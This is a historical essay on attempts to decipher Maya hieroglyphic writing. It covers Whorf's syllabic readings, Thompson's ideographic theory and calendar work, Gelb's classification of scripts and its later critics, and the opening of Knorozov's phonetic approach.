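Blom also corresponded with Benjamin Lee Whorf, an American linguist who later became famous for the theory that a language shapes its speakers' thinking. Whorf published a phonetic reading of the glyphs in 1933 and another paper in 1942. He had the knowledge of languages that Blom thought necessary, and he shared Blom's belief that the script recorded speech. Whorf thought that every part of a glyph stood for a syllable or for the syllable's first consonant.

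Whorf's papers were full of mistakes. The fullest criticism came from Eric Thompson, the English archaeologist who was by then the leading authority on the glyphs. Thompson (1950) devoted a three-page appendix of *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing* to Whorf's work, and began it by saying that he had meant to ignore Whorf. He changed his mind because of Whorf's standing as a linguist and the "air of certitude" in his readings.

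Thompson said he objected to Whorf's "lines of reasoning" but not to his conclusions about the nature of the script. He allowed that the structure probably contained "some good stone". He then criticized several of Whorf's readings in detail.

In 1933 Whorf identified the top of the glyph for the month Cumhu as a form of the day sign Ahau, gave it the sound *hu*, and ignored the main sign below. In 1942 he instead assigned *hu* to the main sign, which he took to mean "iguana" (*hu* in Maya). His evidence was a glyph in the Dresden Codex with an iguana above that sign. He thought the iguana repeated the word for emphasis. Thompson replied that on the same pages a turkey's head, a haunch of venison and a pair of fish appear above the same sign. The sign stands for maize, and the combinations represent food offerings, probably tamales with different fillings.

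Thompson was right about this. He also argued that the month's name was probably Cumku, since only the surviving copy of Landa has Cumhu, and that no other Mayan language has a similar name for it. This argument was better than he knew, because Kettunen and Helmke give the end of the month's Classic name as *Ohl*. The glyph therefore represented a different word, and Whorf was looking for the sounds of a Yucatec name in a sign that did not contain them.

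Whorf read the hand sign as *ma*, partly because it stands for the day Manik and partly because he thought Landa's *m* was a badly drawn hand. Thompson pointed out that Whorf had turned Landa's *m* upside down and redrawn it to look more like a hand. Manik is also only the Yucatec name of the day. According to Kettunen and Helmke, the Classic name was probably Chij, which has no *m*.

Whorf read the glyphs beside a count of moons as the syllables *lem*. He cited a grammar by Alfred Tozzer, which he said gave *lem* as a word for counting periods of time. Tozzer's entry reads "For times; hun lem, once". Thompson observed that this refers "not to time, but to times", meaning occurrences, and called such arguments "unbelievably sloppy".

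Whorf's longest reading was of a line above a picture of weaving in the Madrid Codex. He read it as *yama sakal* followed by a god's name, and took this to mean that the god inserts something into the cloth. Thompson concluded that Whorf had misidentified four of the five signs he used, one of which Whorf had read elsewhere as *e*. Thompson also objected that the root *yam* refers to the space between two things, and that Whorf had stretched the dictionary to get "insert". Thompson's last objection is weaker. He doubted that the Maya would have used the word for finished cloth to describe threads still on the loom, but admitted that he was neither a weaver nor a linguist.

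Most of these criticisms were fair. Like de Charencey, Whorf changed the values of signs to suit the word he wanted, and his picture identifications were often wrong. Several of Thompson's objections also rest on the good method of comparing many examples of a glyph to see what scribes put in the same place. Champollion had used much the same method to confirm his phonetic signs.

In one case, though, Thompson missed what the comparison showed about the script. Whorf read the month sign Mac as *ma* plus *ka*. He read the prefix as *ma* because he took it for two hands, wrist to wrist, and the head below as *ka* because he took it for a symbol of death. Thompson replied that nobody had found the prefix drawn as real hands, and that the head was a fish. He was right about both, but Whorf's sounds were right. Scholars now read the prefix as *ma* and the fish as *ka*, from *kay*, "fish", and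 Kettunen and Helmke give the month's Classic name as Mak.

This was partly luck, since Whorf knew the name in advance, as Young had known Ptolemy's. But Thompson now had a fish in a month name that ended in *-ac*, and Landa's list had a sign for *ca*. He did not ask in the appendix whether the fish might have been used for its sound.

### The effect on phonetic work

By 1900 scholars had quickly matched Landa's signs for the days and months with those in the Maya books and inscriptions, and the Dresden librarian Ernst Förstemann had used them, together with the Dresden Codex, to work out the Maya calendar and number system. Attempts to read the script with Landa's alphabet had failed. Kettunen and Helmke think this contrast convinced scholars that the script as a whole could not be phonetic. Around the same time a Madrid edition of Landa's book, in the collection *Relaciones de Yucatán*,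 left out the section on the alphabet.

Landa's calendar signs worked because he had asked for the names of days and months, which the scribes could write as whole words, but his alphabet failed because he had asked for letters. That failure was good evidence that the script was not an alphabet, but it was no evidence against a syllabary. Most critics overlooked this because they treated "phonetic" and "alphabetic" as the same thing. In 1915 Sylvanus Morley, the leading American specialist, wrote that the glyphs had "undeniable traces of phoneticism" but that every attempt to find a phonetic system or alphabet had "signally failed".

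Whorf's failure had a larger effect, because he had a reputation as a linguist and had tried reading the glyphs as syllables. Soon after his first paper, the British scholar Richard Long published counterarguments in *Maya Research*, which Blom edited, and most specialists lost interest in linguistic work on the glyphs. Whorf had made such a bad case that few people troubled to separate his readings from his general idea, though Thompson did so in one paragraph of his appendix.

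The rest of the appendix encouraged readers to forget the distinction. Thompson opens the appendix by placing Whorf in the same "limbo" as Brasseur, de Rosny, de Charencey, Le Plongeon, Cresson and Thomas, and ends by calling Whorf's writings "a direful warning" to others with an uncritical approach. He thus grouped de Rosny, who had recognised the mixture of word signs and sound signs and read the turkey glyph, with Le Plongeon. Thompson had his own reasons for thinking that sound played only a small part in the script. A young scholar who read the appendix in 1950 would have had little reason to reconsider Landa's alphabet.

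## Thompson's theory of Maya writing

Thompson accepted that some Maya signs recorded sounds. *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing*, his 1950 book that also attacks Whorf, describes a mixed script in which some signs are pictures of what they mean, some are rebuses, and many stand for ideas from Maya religion. He cared most about the religious signs and ended the book with a plea to study them, which can give readers the impression that he saw nothing else in the script.

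Thompson had taught himself the glyphs while a student at Cambridge. In 1926 he went to Yucatán to work for Morley, and from 1935 until he retired he worked for the Carnegie Institution of Washington. The obituary *Sir Eric Thompson, 1898-1975* (Hammond 1977) describes a journey he made in 1927 in what is now Belize with Faustino Bol, a Mopan Maya villager. Their long talks convinced him that the living Maya had kept many old customs and religious ideas that no excavation could recover. He therefore tried to understand a sign by finding out what the Maya had believed about the thing it depicted.

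### How a glyph carried meaning

The glyph for the *tun*, a year of 360 days, shows how Thompson reasoned. Its usual form contains the sign for jade. The Aztecs called rain "the precious thing" because crops depended on it, and he assumed that the Maya did too. The sign for jade, also precious, could therefore stand for rain, and so for the year, which brought the rains. Scribes could also write the *tun* with the head of a screech owl, a bird thought to help send the rain, or of a snake associated with water. *Tun* itself means "jade", and Thompson connected *haab*, another word for the year, with *ha*, "water".

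The dates confirm that these forms are equivalent, because the arithmetic works only if each stands for 360 days, but they cannot confirm the mythological explanation of why a scribe might have chosen an owl. Thompson's book often moves from the first kind of claim to the second without much change of tone.

Signs that depicted gods were more complicated, because one god could have several roles. The sun god was also the day Ahau, the number four and the patron of the month Yaxkin, and his face could appear in the glyphs for "east" and "west". A reader had to work out from the context which role the scribe had in mind. Thompson therefore called the glyphs "anagogical", a term from the interpretation of scripture for a hidden spiritual sense. He gave the example of the dog, which the Maya believed had brought fire to mankind and led the dead to the underworld. A glyph of a dog might refer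 to either belief, and only someone who understood the rest of the text could tell which.

Thompson admitted that this made translation uncertain, and that scholars would often have to choose among several renderings even when they knew what nearly every sign meant. He did not find this discouraging, because "our ultimate objective is not the literal word-for-word decipherment of the glyphs". He wanted to understand the mentality, poetry and philosophy of the Maya, and thought he could do that even if he could not decide between two related versions of a difficult passage.

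But the context consisted of other glyphs with the same range of meanings. Although Thompson was a much more careful scholar than Horapollo, his dog glyph has the same problem as Horapollo's vulture sign, which had ten meanings and no rule for choosing among them.

Thompson's later article *Pictorial Synonyms and Homonyms in the Maya Dresden Codex* discusses three pictures of a dog coming down from the sky with a torch in each paw. He relied partly on two copies of a lost map from Oaxaca, in southern Mexico. One copy marks a place called Lightning Hill with a zigzag coming out of the clouds, and the other shows a dog descending from the sky in the same place. He also cited two Mayan languages in which the name of a weed could mean either "tongue of thunder" or "dog's tongue". He concluded that the dog stood for lightning, and withdrew his earlier view that it stood for drought. This account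 of the pictures is persuasive, but it does not show how the dog glyph was pronounced. Thompson simply read it as *pek*, the everyday Yucatec word for a dog, which brought him into conflict with Knorozov.

### Signs without a fixed language

Thompson also doubted that Maya texts followed the order of speech. He thought the scribe supplied the essential parts, and the reader arranged them and added the small grammatical words. The reader could be a priest who spoke Yucatec, Chol, Tzeltal or Chontal. Signs that work this way are ideograms in the strict sense.

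Thompson's explanation of the glyph for "west" shows how this assumption could mislead him. The glyph has a hand over the sun. He had concluded from other texts that the hand meant completion, so he read the glyph as "end of sun". The Yucatec word for "west" is *chikin*, and an old vocabulary of Chol gives *u yochib kin*, "the entrance of the sun". Neither means "end of sun", so he decided that the glyph expressed "a parallel idea" and not a spoken word. Kettunen and Helmke transcribe "west" in a royal title from Tikal, in Guatemala, as *ochk'in*, which combines *och*, "enter", and *k'in*, "sun". The Chol phrase contains the same two words. Thompson had quoted nearly the right answer but passed over it because it did not fit his interpretation of the picture.

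He was not consistent about this. Elsewhere in the book he insists that small differences between glyphs reflect different phrases in spoken Maya, which a translator should preserve. For example, some inscriptions give a day and then add a glyph for "day", which Thompson and other scholars had earlier taken for padding. He now thought the texts were a kind of blank verse, with the extra glyphs added for rhythm, and remarked that the Maya poets, like Shakespeare, were not trying to use as few words as possible.

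### The signs he read by sound

Thompson thought the Maya used rebus writing a great deal. One of his examples was the moon sign. The word for "moon" is *u* in most of the lowland languages, and in Yucatec *u* also means "his", "her" or "its". A moon sign sometimes appears with a hand in front of the glyph for a period of time, where a reference to the moon would make no sense, so Thompson read it as the possessive *u*. He found support for this reading in passages where one scribe had used the moon sign and another had used a bracket-shaped sign, which Landa's alphabet gives as *u*.

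He was right about the bracket, which is a *u*, but scholars now read the moon-shaped ending as *ja*, a common verb ending. Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin (2016), in *The Syllabic Sign we and an Apologia for Delayed Decipherment*, read the signs *chu-ku-ja* on a carved panel as the verb "was captured". The hand with the moon sign likewise means that a period "was completed". Thompson got the sense of the passage right, but he mistook a verb ending for a pronoun. This made the possessive seem to move from one side of a glyph to the other, which was part of his evidence that the order of the signs did not follow speech.

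Other rebuses were weaker. Scribes could write a period of twenty days with either a moon or the head of a frog. Thompson explained this with the word *po*, which means "frog" or "toad" in a number of Mayan languages and "moon" in some languages of the Guatemalan highlands. The inscriptions come from the lowlands, where the ordinary word for the moon was different. He suggested that *po* was once a title of the moon goddess there too, and that people had kept it from the missionaries who compiled the dictionaries. That is possible, but the same argument could explain why almost any word is missing from the dictionaries.

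Thompson also found Landa's alphabet "of some value". He proposed Maya words to explain about a dozen of its signs. For instance, he traced *ca* to *cai*, "fish", and *cu* to the glyph for *cuch*, "burden". He expected the list to help with other glyphs.

Thompson did not expect Maya writing to have a set of signs for syllables. He wrote that its symbols usually stood for words and "occasionally perhaps" for the syllables of compound words. His discussion of the katun, a period of twenty *tuns*, shows how firmly he held this view. Someone had suggested that part of the katun glyph was a rebus for *ca*, the first syllable of the name. Thompson made the fair objection that the *k* of *katun* is a different consonant from the *c* of *ca*. He added that the Maya were unlikely to have used one syllable of a word in this way unless it was the word's root.

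Under this restriction, a scribe could use a rebus to replace one word with another that sounded like it, but could not build a word from pieces that had no meaning by themselves. Thomas Young had similarly put together the name "Remesses" from three whole Coptic words. Thompson therefore had to work out each glyph separately, since the sound of a sign in one word did not show how it was used in another.

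### The fish and the comb

Thompson's most admired reading was of two glyphs that help readers get from one date in an inscription to another. A Maya date such as 6 Cimi 4 Zec gives a day in a 260-day ritual cycle, then a day in a 365-day year. Many inscriptions give one date, then a number of days, called a distance number, then a second date. A glyph beside the distance number often shows whether to count forwards or backwards.

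Each of the two glyphs has the same main sign, which can be either a fish's head or a sign for jade. Thompson interpreted them as follows:

1. The jade sign also stands for the day Muluc. The matching Aztec day is called "water", and the Maya associated Muluc with a fish called the *xoc*, a kind of shark.
2. *Xoc* is also the Yucatec for "count". The fish is therefore a rebus for "count", and the jade sign, through its connection with water, stands for the fish.
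3. One of the glyphs begins with a sign like Landa's *i*. In other passages this sign comes between a distance number and a later date, so it should mean "forward".
4. The same glyph ends with Landa's *ti*, which means "to" or "at" in Yucatec. The whole is therefore "count forward to".
5. The other glyph has no *i* and has an additional ending. The ending must reverse the direction, giving "count backward to".

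A passage on a stairway at Copan shows both glyphs in use. It has a distance number of 11 *tuns*, 14 twenty-day periods and 6 days, or 4,246 days. The backward glyph goes with the earlier date, 11 Ahau, and the forward glyph with the later one, 6 Cimi. Counting 4,246 days on from 11 Ahau leads to 6 Cimi.

Thompson also showed that the glyphs could resolve an ambiguous date. The front of a lintel at Yaxchilan has a distance number of 15,260 days, nearly 42 years, followed by the forward glyph and the date 3 Imix 14 Ch'en. The number alone allows a starting point either that long before the date or that long after it. The forward glyph rules out the later one and leaves 5 Imix 4 Mac, which is the date carved on the underside of the same lintel. If the underside had been destroyed, a scholar could still have restored its date.

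The reading nevertheless turned out to be wrong. Stuart (1990), in *The Decipherment of "Directional Count Glyphs" in Maya Inscriptions*, argued that the supposed "count" glyphs spell *u-ti*, for the verb *ut*, "come to pass", and that this works wherever they occur. The usual reading of the forward glyph today is *i-u-ti*:

| Part of the forward glyph | Thompson | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
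| Sign like Landa's *i* | "forward" | *i*, "and then" |
| Fish's head or jade sign | *xoc*, "count" | *u* |
| Landa's *ti* | "to" | *ti* |
| Whole glyph | "count forward to" | "and then it happened" |

The backward glyph adds an ending that puts the event further in the past, giving "it had happened". Thompson's predictions about dates held because "and then it happened" moves a story to a later date, while "it had happened" refers back to an earlier one. He had correctly worked out what the glyphs did for the reader. Arithmetic could confirm the direction of the count, but not whether the word was "count" or "happen".

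Landa's alphabet would have given Thompson the first and last syllables of the verb. He recognised both signs, but he treated the *i* as a symbol for "forward" and admitted that he could not suggest a Maya word for it. He read the *ti* as a complete word. To get the verb, he would have had to read all three signs as sounds with no meaning of their own.

The fish's head was also harder to recognise as a *u* because there were so many other signs for that syllable. Matsumoto writes in *Graphemic Variation in Morphosyntactic Context* that *u* was the syllable Maya scribes wrote most often, with more than a dozen signs for it. Thompson had noticed that the bracket and the fish's head could occupy the same place in a glyph connected with the moon, but he thought the choice changed the meaning from "of" to "count". He called it "a sorry performance" when scholars translated a whole group of such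 signs the same way. His demand for precision is admirable, but here it led him to give different meanings to two spellings of the same syllable.

Thompson also read a separate sign, the comb, as *xoc*. He found that this small sign could replace a fish's head in the glyph for the month Mac. He suggested that it was the fish's back fin, though he allowed that it might be a water lily. Mora-Marin (2000), in *The Syllabic Value of Sign T77 as k'i*, gives essentially the same explanation, that the comb is a fin and stands for the whole fish, but he reads both signs as the syllable *ka*. This is Landa's *ca*, derived from the word for "fish", as Thompson had proposed.

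Thompson had treated two different heads as the same fish. The head in the glyph for the month Mac stands for *ka*, and the one in the date glyphs stands for *u*. Whorf correctly read the month's name as *ma-ka*, while Thompson mistakenly read the idea of counting into it.

The comb also undermines Thompson's clearest example of free sign order. In the glyph for the month Zec, it comes before the main sign on the monuments and after it in the Dresden Codex, and he concluded that its position made no difference. Thompson himself had matched the main sign with Landa's *c*, whose Spanish name sounds like *se*. With Landa's values, the signs in the codex are *se-ka*, which spells Zec as a Yucatec speaker would pronounce it. On the monuments, *ka* comes first because they spell the month's older name, Kaseew.

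### His "reasonably certain" decipherments

Near the end of the book, Thompson lists about thirty "reasonably certain" new decipherments. Most concern weather and crops, and come from the almanacs in the Dresden Codex, where each short text normally has a picture below it. He argued that these texts give an action, then the god responsible, then the resulting good or bad luck.

That outline has lasted well. One passage in the codex shows four gods drilling for fire, and Kettunen and Helmke translate the caption for one of them, a death god, as "drilling are the tidings of Ahkan, poor augury". The caption gives the action, then the god's name, then the luck, and "drilling" is on Thompson's list.

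Several other entries hold up:

- **Tree.** Thompson read this sign as *te*, and scholars still read it as *te'*, "tree" or "wood". He also recognised that scribes used it for its sound, as a suffix attached to numbers.
- **Burden.** He read the glyph as *cuch*, which is the right word. He had noticed that it contains Landa's *cu*, the first syllable of the word.
- **Bolon-Yocte.** He read this god's name from the number nine (*bolon*), the dog's head that stands for the day Oc, and the sign *te*. Modern versions of the name are very similar.

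His entry for "drought" has good support from the pictures. On one page of the Dresden Codex, the glyph appears above a dying deer. In his later article, Thompson pointed out that "deer death" was a stock Yucatec expression for drought and occurs in a prophecy of drought in one of the Books of Chilam Balam, colonial Maya manuscripts in the Latin alphabet. Here he used mythology and folklore as he had recommended, and the method works because a picture, a glyph and a phrase from another source agree.

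The list also includes "*xoc* (count)", on which he had spent more effort than on almost any other entry. He also declared that the supposed Mars tables in the Dresden Codex were actually almanacs about rain. Kettunen and Helmke mention more recent research suggesting that the codex may record a Mars cycle after all.

The German Mayanist Thomas Barthel, who corresponded with Thompson for decades, estimated in an obituary, *Sir J. Eric S. Thompson (1898-1975)* (Barthel 1979), that perhaps "only" a few dozen of Thompson's readings would survive. He added that linking signs to units of the language, which sounds simple in retrospect, had opened the way to reliable readings in the 1940s. Barthel was writing about a friend, but his assessment is fair. Thompson's successful readings are mostly ones in which he looked for a Maya word and had a picture or a fixed formula to check it against.

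### The calendar

Thompson's work on dates has lasted better than his readings. He made his name with it in 1926, when he visited the ruins of Coba in Yucatán and read the dates on its monuments. Hammond writes that Morley did not believe him until another trip to the site persuaded him.

The following year Thompson published a correlation of the Maya and European calendars. An inscription can give an exact date in the Maya count, but scholars need a known link between the two calendars to convert it into a year BC or AD. Colonial Maya books supply one, because they name the katuns of the Spanish conquest. The Maya named each katun after the day on which it ended. This was always an Ahau, and its number dropped by two each time, from 13 Ahau to 11 Ahau, 9 Ahau and so on. After thirteen katuns, or about 256 years, the names began again. The colonial books therefore show where the conquest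 fell within a round of thirteen katuns, but not in which round.

Scholars write the full count as five numbers, the second of which counts katuns. In Thompson's correlation, the Katun 13 Ahau that ended around the time of the conquest is 11.16.0.0.0. The American archaeologist Herbert Spinden preferred 12.9.0.0.0, thirteen katuns later in the count. If Spinden was right, the inscriptions are 256 years older than Thompson thought. The captives in the panel that Zender, Beliaev and Davletshin discuss were taken in August 783 by their dating, which is close to Thompson's, but in about 527 by Spinden's.

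The American newspaperman Joseph Goodman first proposed Thompson's correlation of the Maya and Christian calendars in 1905, and the Yucatecan scholar Juan Martínez Hernández revived it in 1926. Thompson adjusted it by a few days and argued for it in further papers, and it now carries all three names. But in a popular history he wrote with Thomas Gann in 1931, he deferred to Gann and used Spinden's dates. In 1977 Hammond described Thompson's version as almost universally adopted.

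Thompson also discovered a cycle of 819 days, the product of 7, 9 and 13, which all had ritual importance. He found it by comparing dates accompanied by the same group of glyphs. In 1949, too late for the main text of his book, archaeologists at Palenque found a tablet with another date that falls on the cycle. Thompson reported it in an addendum, though he noted that the glyphs beside it did not follow the usual pattern. Few of his mythological readings were ever checked against new evidence in this way.

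Thompson believed that the monuments were about time and the gods, not the lives of kings, which made the calendar seem even more central than it was. Neither his work on the calendar nor his 1962 catalogue of Maya signs depended on that belief. Specialists still refer to signs by their numbers in his catalogue, such as T25 for the comb.

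## Gelb's classification of writing systems

Thompson never doubted that Maya glyphs were writing, but two years after his book appeared, Ignace Gelb put them in a lower category. Gelb (1907–1985) was a Polish-born scholar of Mesopotamian languages at the University of Chicago who had also worked since about 1931 on deciphering the "Hittite hieroglyphs" of ancient Turkey and Syria. In *A study of writing*, Gelb (1952) classified all the world's scripts and set out a rule for how they develop. A revised edition followed in 1963, and for decades most general accounts of the subject started from his scheme.

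### The order of development

Gelb began with what he called forerunners of writing, marks that convey a meaning without recording words. One of his examples is a rock drawing beside a steep trail in New Mexico that shows a mountain goat standing upright and a horse and rider upside down. It warns travellers that a goat can climb the path but a horse will fall. Like a no-smoking symbol, the drawing has no fixed wording. Gelb's forerunners also include marks that identify an owner or aid memory.

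Full writing, in his view, began when people used signs systematically for their sound, usually through the rebus. From there he distinguished three types:

1. **Word-syllabic** scripts have signs for whole words and signs for syllables. This is the type that most scholars now call logosyllabic.
2. **Syllabic** scripts have only, or almost only, signs for syllables.
3. **Alphabetic** scripts have signs for single consonants and vowels.

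Gelb held that scripts go through these types in this order, without skipping any or going back. He called this the principle of unidirectional development. In his view, a script can stop developing at any point, as Chinese did at the first type, and people can start with a syllabary or an alphabet only if they have borrowed the idea, directly or indirectly, from a script that went through the earlier types.

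Gelb classed seven scripts of the ancient Near East and Asia as word-syllabic: Sumerian, Egyptian, Chinese, the Hittite hieroglyphs, Proto-Elamite (from what is now Iran), the script of the Indus Valley, and the Cretan scripts. Nobody could read the last three when he was writing the book.

Egyptian did not fit Gelb's scheme easily. Egyptologists hold that the mouth sign stands for the consonant *r*. But if Egyptian had signs for single consonants, a word-syllabic script would have contained something like alphabetic signs from the start, before any syllabary existed. Gelb said instead that the mouth sign stood for a syllable beginning with *r* whose vowel the scribe left open, such as *ra*, *ri* or *ru*. Both descriptions fit the same spellings, but only Gelb's keeps Egyptian where his scheme required it to be.

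He was also inclined to think that all seven scripts owed something to Sumerian, the oldest. On this view, the Chinese had heard of writing from the west and then devised their own version. The studies he cited for this came from a period when scholars were keen to find foreign origins for Chinese civilisation. Most specialists now think the Chinese invented writing independently.

### Why he left out Maya

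Gelb dealt with the Maya and the Aztecs under the forerunners. He accepted that both had made some use of the rebus, but thought they had never done so systematically. His main evidence about the Maya was that nobody had read their texts:

1. If a script is phonetic and scholars know the language behind it, they must eventually decipher it.
2. People still speak Mayan languages, so scholars know them well.
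3. Nobody has deciphered the Maya script.
4. The Maya script is therefore not phonetic.

In *A Study of Writing* (1952), Gelb argued that Maya writing was not phonetic because it was still undeciphered. He based this on what he called the most important principle in the theory of decipherment, that a phonetic script can and eventually must be deciphered if its underlying language is known, and he considered his conclusion inescapable. In the same year, Knorozov published the opposite conclusion, that Maya writing was partly phonetic.

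Gelb also argued that the cultures of the Americas did not bear comparison with those of the ancient Near East, so there was no reason to expect writing of the same quality from them. He complained that the Maya signs had hardly changed in centuries, and that the elaborate heads scribes could use in place of simpler signs were wasteful. But he counted Egyptian as full writing, although its scribes carved detailed birds and animals for about 3,500 years.

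Leaving out Maya was also convenient for Gelb, because a word-syllabic script in Central America would almost certainly have been a case of people inventing full writing without help from Sumer.

### Testing the argument

The first difficulty is that Gelb assumed only that scholars must *eventually* decipher a phonetic script, but his conclusion requires that they would have done so by 1952.

By 1800, Europeans had had a Coptic grammar for more than 150 years but had not produced one correct reading of Egyptian hieroglyphs. A scholar applying Gelb's argument then would have concluded that hieroglyphs were not phonetic, and Champollion would have proved him wrong within 25 years. Landa's account of Maya writing had been in print for only 88 years when Gelb's book came out.

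Gelb's own book contains another awkward case. In 1905 the archaeologist Flinders Petrie found a group of short inscriptions in the Sinai desert, in which the Egyptologist Alan Gardiner recognised a Semitic word for "Lady", *bʿlt*. Gelb accepted this reading but was sceptical of the fuller decipherment that the American scholar William Albright proposed in 1948. So in his own judgement, scholars had failed for over forty years to read a phonetic script in a language closely related to several they knew well. He did not conclude that the Sinai signs were not phonetic. He could blame the failure on a shortage of evidence, since there were only a few dozen inscriptions, most of them damaged.

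The same goes for *rongorongo*, the undeciphered script of Easter Island. Scholars know the island's language, but only about two dozen objects with the script survive, so their failure to read it is very weak evidence of what kind of script it is.

The argument can still carry some weight as a matter of probability. Suppose that someone in 1952 thought it equally likely, before considering the failures, that the Maya script was phonetic or not. If it was not phonetic, nobody would have deciphered it by sound, so the failure was certain. What the failure proves then depends on how likely scholars were to have succeeded if it *was* phonetic:

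| Chance of success by 1952 if the script was phonetic | Chance that it was phonetic, given that they failed |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9 percent |
| 50 percent | 33 percent |
| 10 percent | 47 percent |

Gelb's conclusion is reasonable, though not certain, with the first figure, but with the last the failure is almost no evidence for it. He therefore needed to show that scholars had made a serious attempt with a method that could have worked, and the record is poor on both counts.

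From Brasseur to Whorf, scholars who tried phonetic readings had mostly looked for an alphabet or changed a sign's value to suit the word they wanted. Nobody had run the obvious test of reading Landa's signs as syllables with fixed values and checking whether this produced words throughout the Maya books.

According to UNC Libraries, Constantine Rafinesque, the Franco-American scholar who worked out the Maya bar-and-dot number system, suggested in 1832 that the glyphs recorded spoken Mayan. Most Mayanists rejected the idea. Gelb took the lack of phonetic readings as evidence that the script was not phonetic, but there were few readings partly because specialists already believed this and had stopped looking for them.

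The second premise was stronger, though it also had a less obvious problem. The Penn Museum lists the help available, including dozens of modern studies of the languages and a colonial literature written in European letters, such as the Chilam Balam books from Yucatán and the *Popol Vuh*, an epic from highland Guatemala. The museum remarks that anyone familiar with the decipherment of Egyptian or cuneiform must find the lack of progress strange, as Gelb did. But scholars mostly consulted dictionaries of Yucatec, which is not the language of most of the inscriptions.

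Knowing a language also does not help anyone decipher a script until someone connects the two. Archaeologists had been finding clay tablets in Linear B, a Cretan script, since 1900. In 1952 the English architect Michael Ventris discovered that their language was an early form of Greek, which many scholars could have read if they had known to try it.

Gelb's rule perversely exempted scripts whose language was unknown, so he accepted the Indus signs as full writing although nobody knew what language they recorded, if any. Some scholars now doubt that they are writing at all. If every Mayan language had died out in the sixteenth century, Gelb would have lost his best reason for excluding the glyphs. He even compiled sign counts for word-syllabic scripts, and the Maya total is of the same order as the Sumerian and Egyptian ones.

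### The revised edition

By 1963 Gelb knew of Knorozov's work. In a note to his discussion of the Maya, he acknowledged the phonetic studies of both Whorf and Knorozov with some favour, but treated them as much the same. He probably would not have done so if he had looked closely, since Whorf had changed the values of his signs from word to word and Knorozov had not. Gelb left Maya where it was in his classification. The decipherment of Linear B, which bore directly on his theory of decipherment, also led him to make only slight changes.

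This seems to have been typical of Gelb. In 1931 he had recognised that the language of the Hittite hieroglyphs might be Luwian, a relative of Hittite, but he went on calling the script Hittite even as the evidence for Luwian grew.

### How later scholars replaced the scheme

The American sinologist John DeFrancis argued in *Visible Speech* (1989) that no full writing system can work without representing sound. He pointed out that most Chinese characters contain a component that hints at their pronunciation. The character for *mā*, "mother", combines the sign for "woman" with the sign for *mǎ*, "horse", which is used only for its sound. DeFrancis grouped Chinese, Sumerian and Maya together as scripts that write syllables and add signs for meaning. He classed Egyptian separately because its phonetic signs stand for consonants.

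Peter Daniels, an American scholar of writing systems, objected to the principle of development itself. In Language Log's *Script origin and typology, part 1*, he describes becoming dissatisfied with Gelb's claims that Phoenician and related scripts were syllabaries that left the vowel unspecified, and that the scripts of Ethiopia and India were a form of alphabet.

Both look wrong given how the scripts work. Harris, in *The Origin of Writing*, describes the Japanese syllabaries, in which each sign stands for a vowel or for a consonant plus a vowel, such as *ka* or *sa*. Phoenician instead has one sign for *k*, whatever vowel follows. In the Ethiopic script, *ka*, *ki* and *ku* have different signs, but these are variations on one basic shape.

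The Ethiopic script developed from a consonantal script related to Phoenician. Classing the older script as a kind of alphabet and the newer one as a kind of syllabary would have contradicted Gelb's principle that syllabaries develop into alphabets and never the other way. Daniels concluded that Gelb had chosen his labels to save the principle, and that the principle was false. This criticism is convincing, and it also applies to Gelb's treatment of Egyptian consonants.

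In 1990 Daniels gave the two troublesome types their own names. He called a script that represents only consonants an *abjad*, after the first letters of the Arabic alphabet in its old order. He used *abugida*, after the first signs of an Ethiopic sequence, for a script in which each basic sign stands for a consonant with a built-in vowel and changes form to show other vowels. Both terms are now standard.

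| Script | Gelb's type | Usual description today |
|---|---|---|
| Sumerian | word-syllabic | logosyllabic |
| Chinese | word-syllabic | logosyllabic |
| Egyptian | word-syllabic | word signs mixed with consonant signs |
| Maya | forerunner of writing | logosyllabic |
| Phoenician | syllabic | abjad |
| Japanese kana | syllabic | syllabary |
| Ethiopic, scripts of India | alphabetic | abugida |
| Greek | alphabetic | alphabet |

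Other scholars doubted that any single line of development could explain the history of writing. In 1998 the Canadian archaeologist Bruce Trigger used that history to test theories of cultural evolution, and argued that scripts had developed differently because of the structure of particular languages and borrowing between peoples. Coulmas, in *Writing Systems*, adds that materials and uses mattered as well as structure. Cuneiform, for instance, would not have developed as it did without the plentiful clay in Mesopotamian cities.

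### What is left of it

Gelb's word-syllabic type has survived, and the best evidence for it may be Maya writing, which he excluded from it. Houston's *Overture to The First Writing* lists the earliest scripts to represent sound and meaning systematically as cuneiform, Proto-Elamite, Egyptian, Chinese, and Maya with its Central American precursors. Because Maya writing arose independently, it supports Gelb's view that invented writing begins as word-syllabic.

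Daniels's explanation is that people invent writing only if most of the basic words and word parts in their language are one syllable long, as in Sumerian, Chinese and Mayan languages. A picture of a thing then also stands for a syllable, and can easily be used for another word that sounds the same. Egyptian, with its many roots of three consonants, is harder to fit into this account.

Gelb was also right to treat the use of pictures for their sound as the decisive step. Valério and Ferrara compared invented scripts whose signs are mostly pictures and found reliable patterns in how the signs acquired their sounds. Gelb was less reliable on the details. Harris quotes his opinion that acrophony, the use of a picture for the first sound of its name, "seems to play no part in the history of writing", apart from a few exceptions. The Maya sign *ka* takes its sound from the word for "fish" without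 its last consonant, which suggests that scribes could be freer with a picture's name than Gelb allowed.

Gelb's category of forerunners has turned out to be useful for Maya, but for a much earlier period than he had in mind. *When is non-writing writing?* defines writing as marks from which a reader can recover an utterance more or less exactly without help from the person who made them. The paper suggests that, by this definition, the earliest cuneiform and Central American glyphs did not yet write particular languages. The inscriptions that Thompson and Gelb were arguing about are many centuries later, and by then a scribe could spell *ba-la-ma* and expect a reader to say the word for "jaguar".

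## Knorozov's phonetic method and its slow acceptance

In October 1952 Yuri Knorozov, a 29-year-old researcher at a Leningrad museum, published a paper arguing that Landa's signs had the sounds Landa had given them. Knorozov (1922–1999) had studied Egyptology in Moscow. He would not see a Maya ruin until about 1990, so he worked from printed copies of the three Maya books then known. According to a popular story, repeated in UNC Libraries' *Yuri V. Knorozov (1922–1999)*, he saved one of these copies from a burning library in Berlin at the end of the war. Shortly before he died, Knorozov denied this, saying that there had been no fire and that the books had reached Moscow in boxes the Germans had packed.

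Few specialists expected a breakthrough. In 1945 the German scholar Paul Schellhas, who had identified the glyphs of the main Maya gods by comparing captions with pictures, concluded that the script could not be deciphered, even in principle. Knorozov observed that after a century of work scholars understood about as many signs as Landa had explained in the 1560s, and did not know how to pronounce the ones they had added.

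### The argument from other scripts

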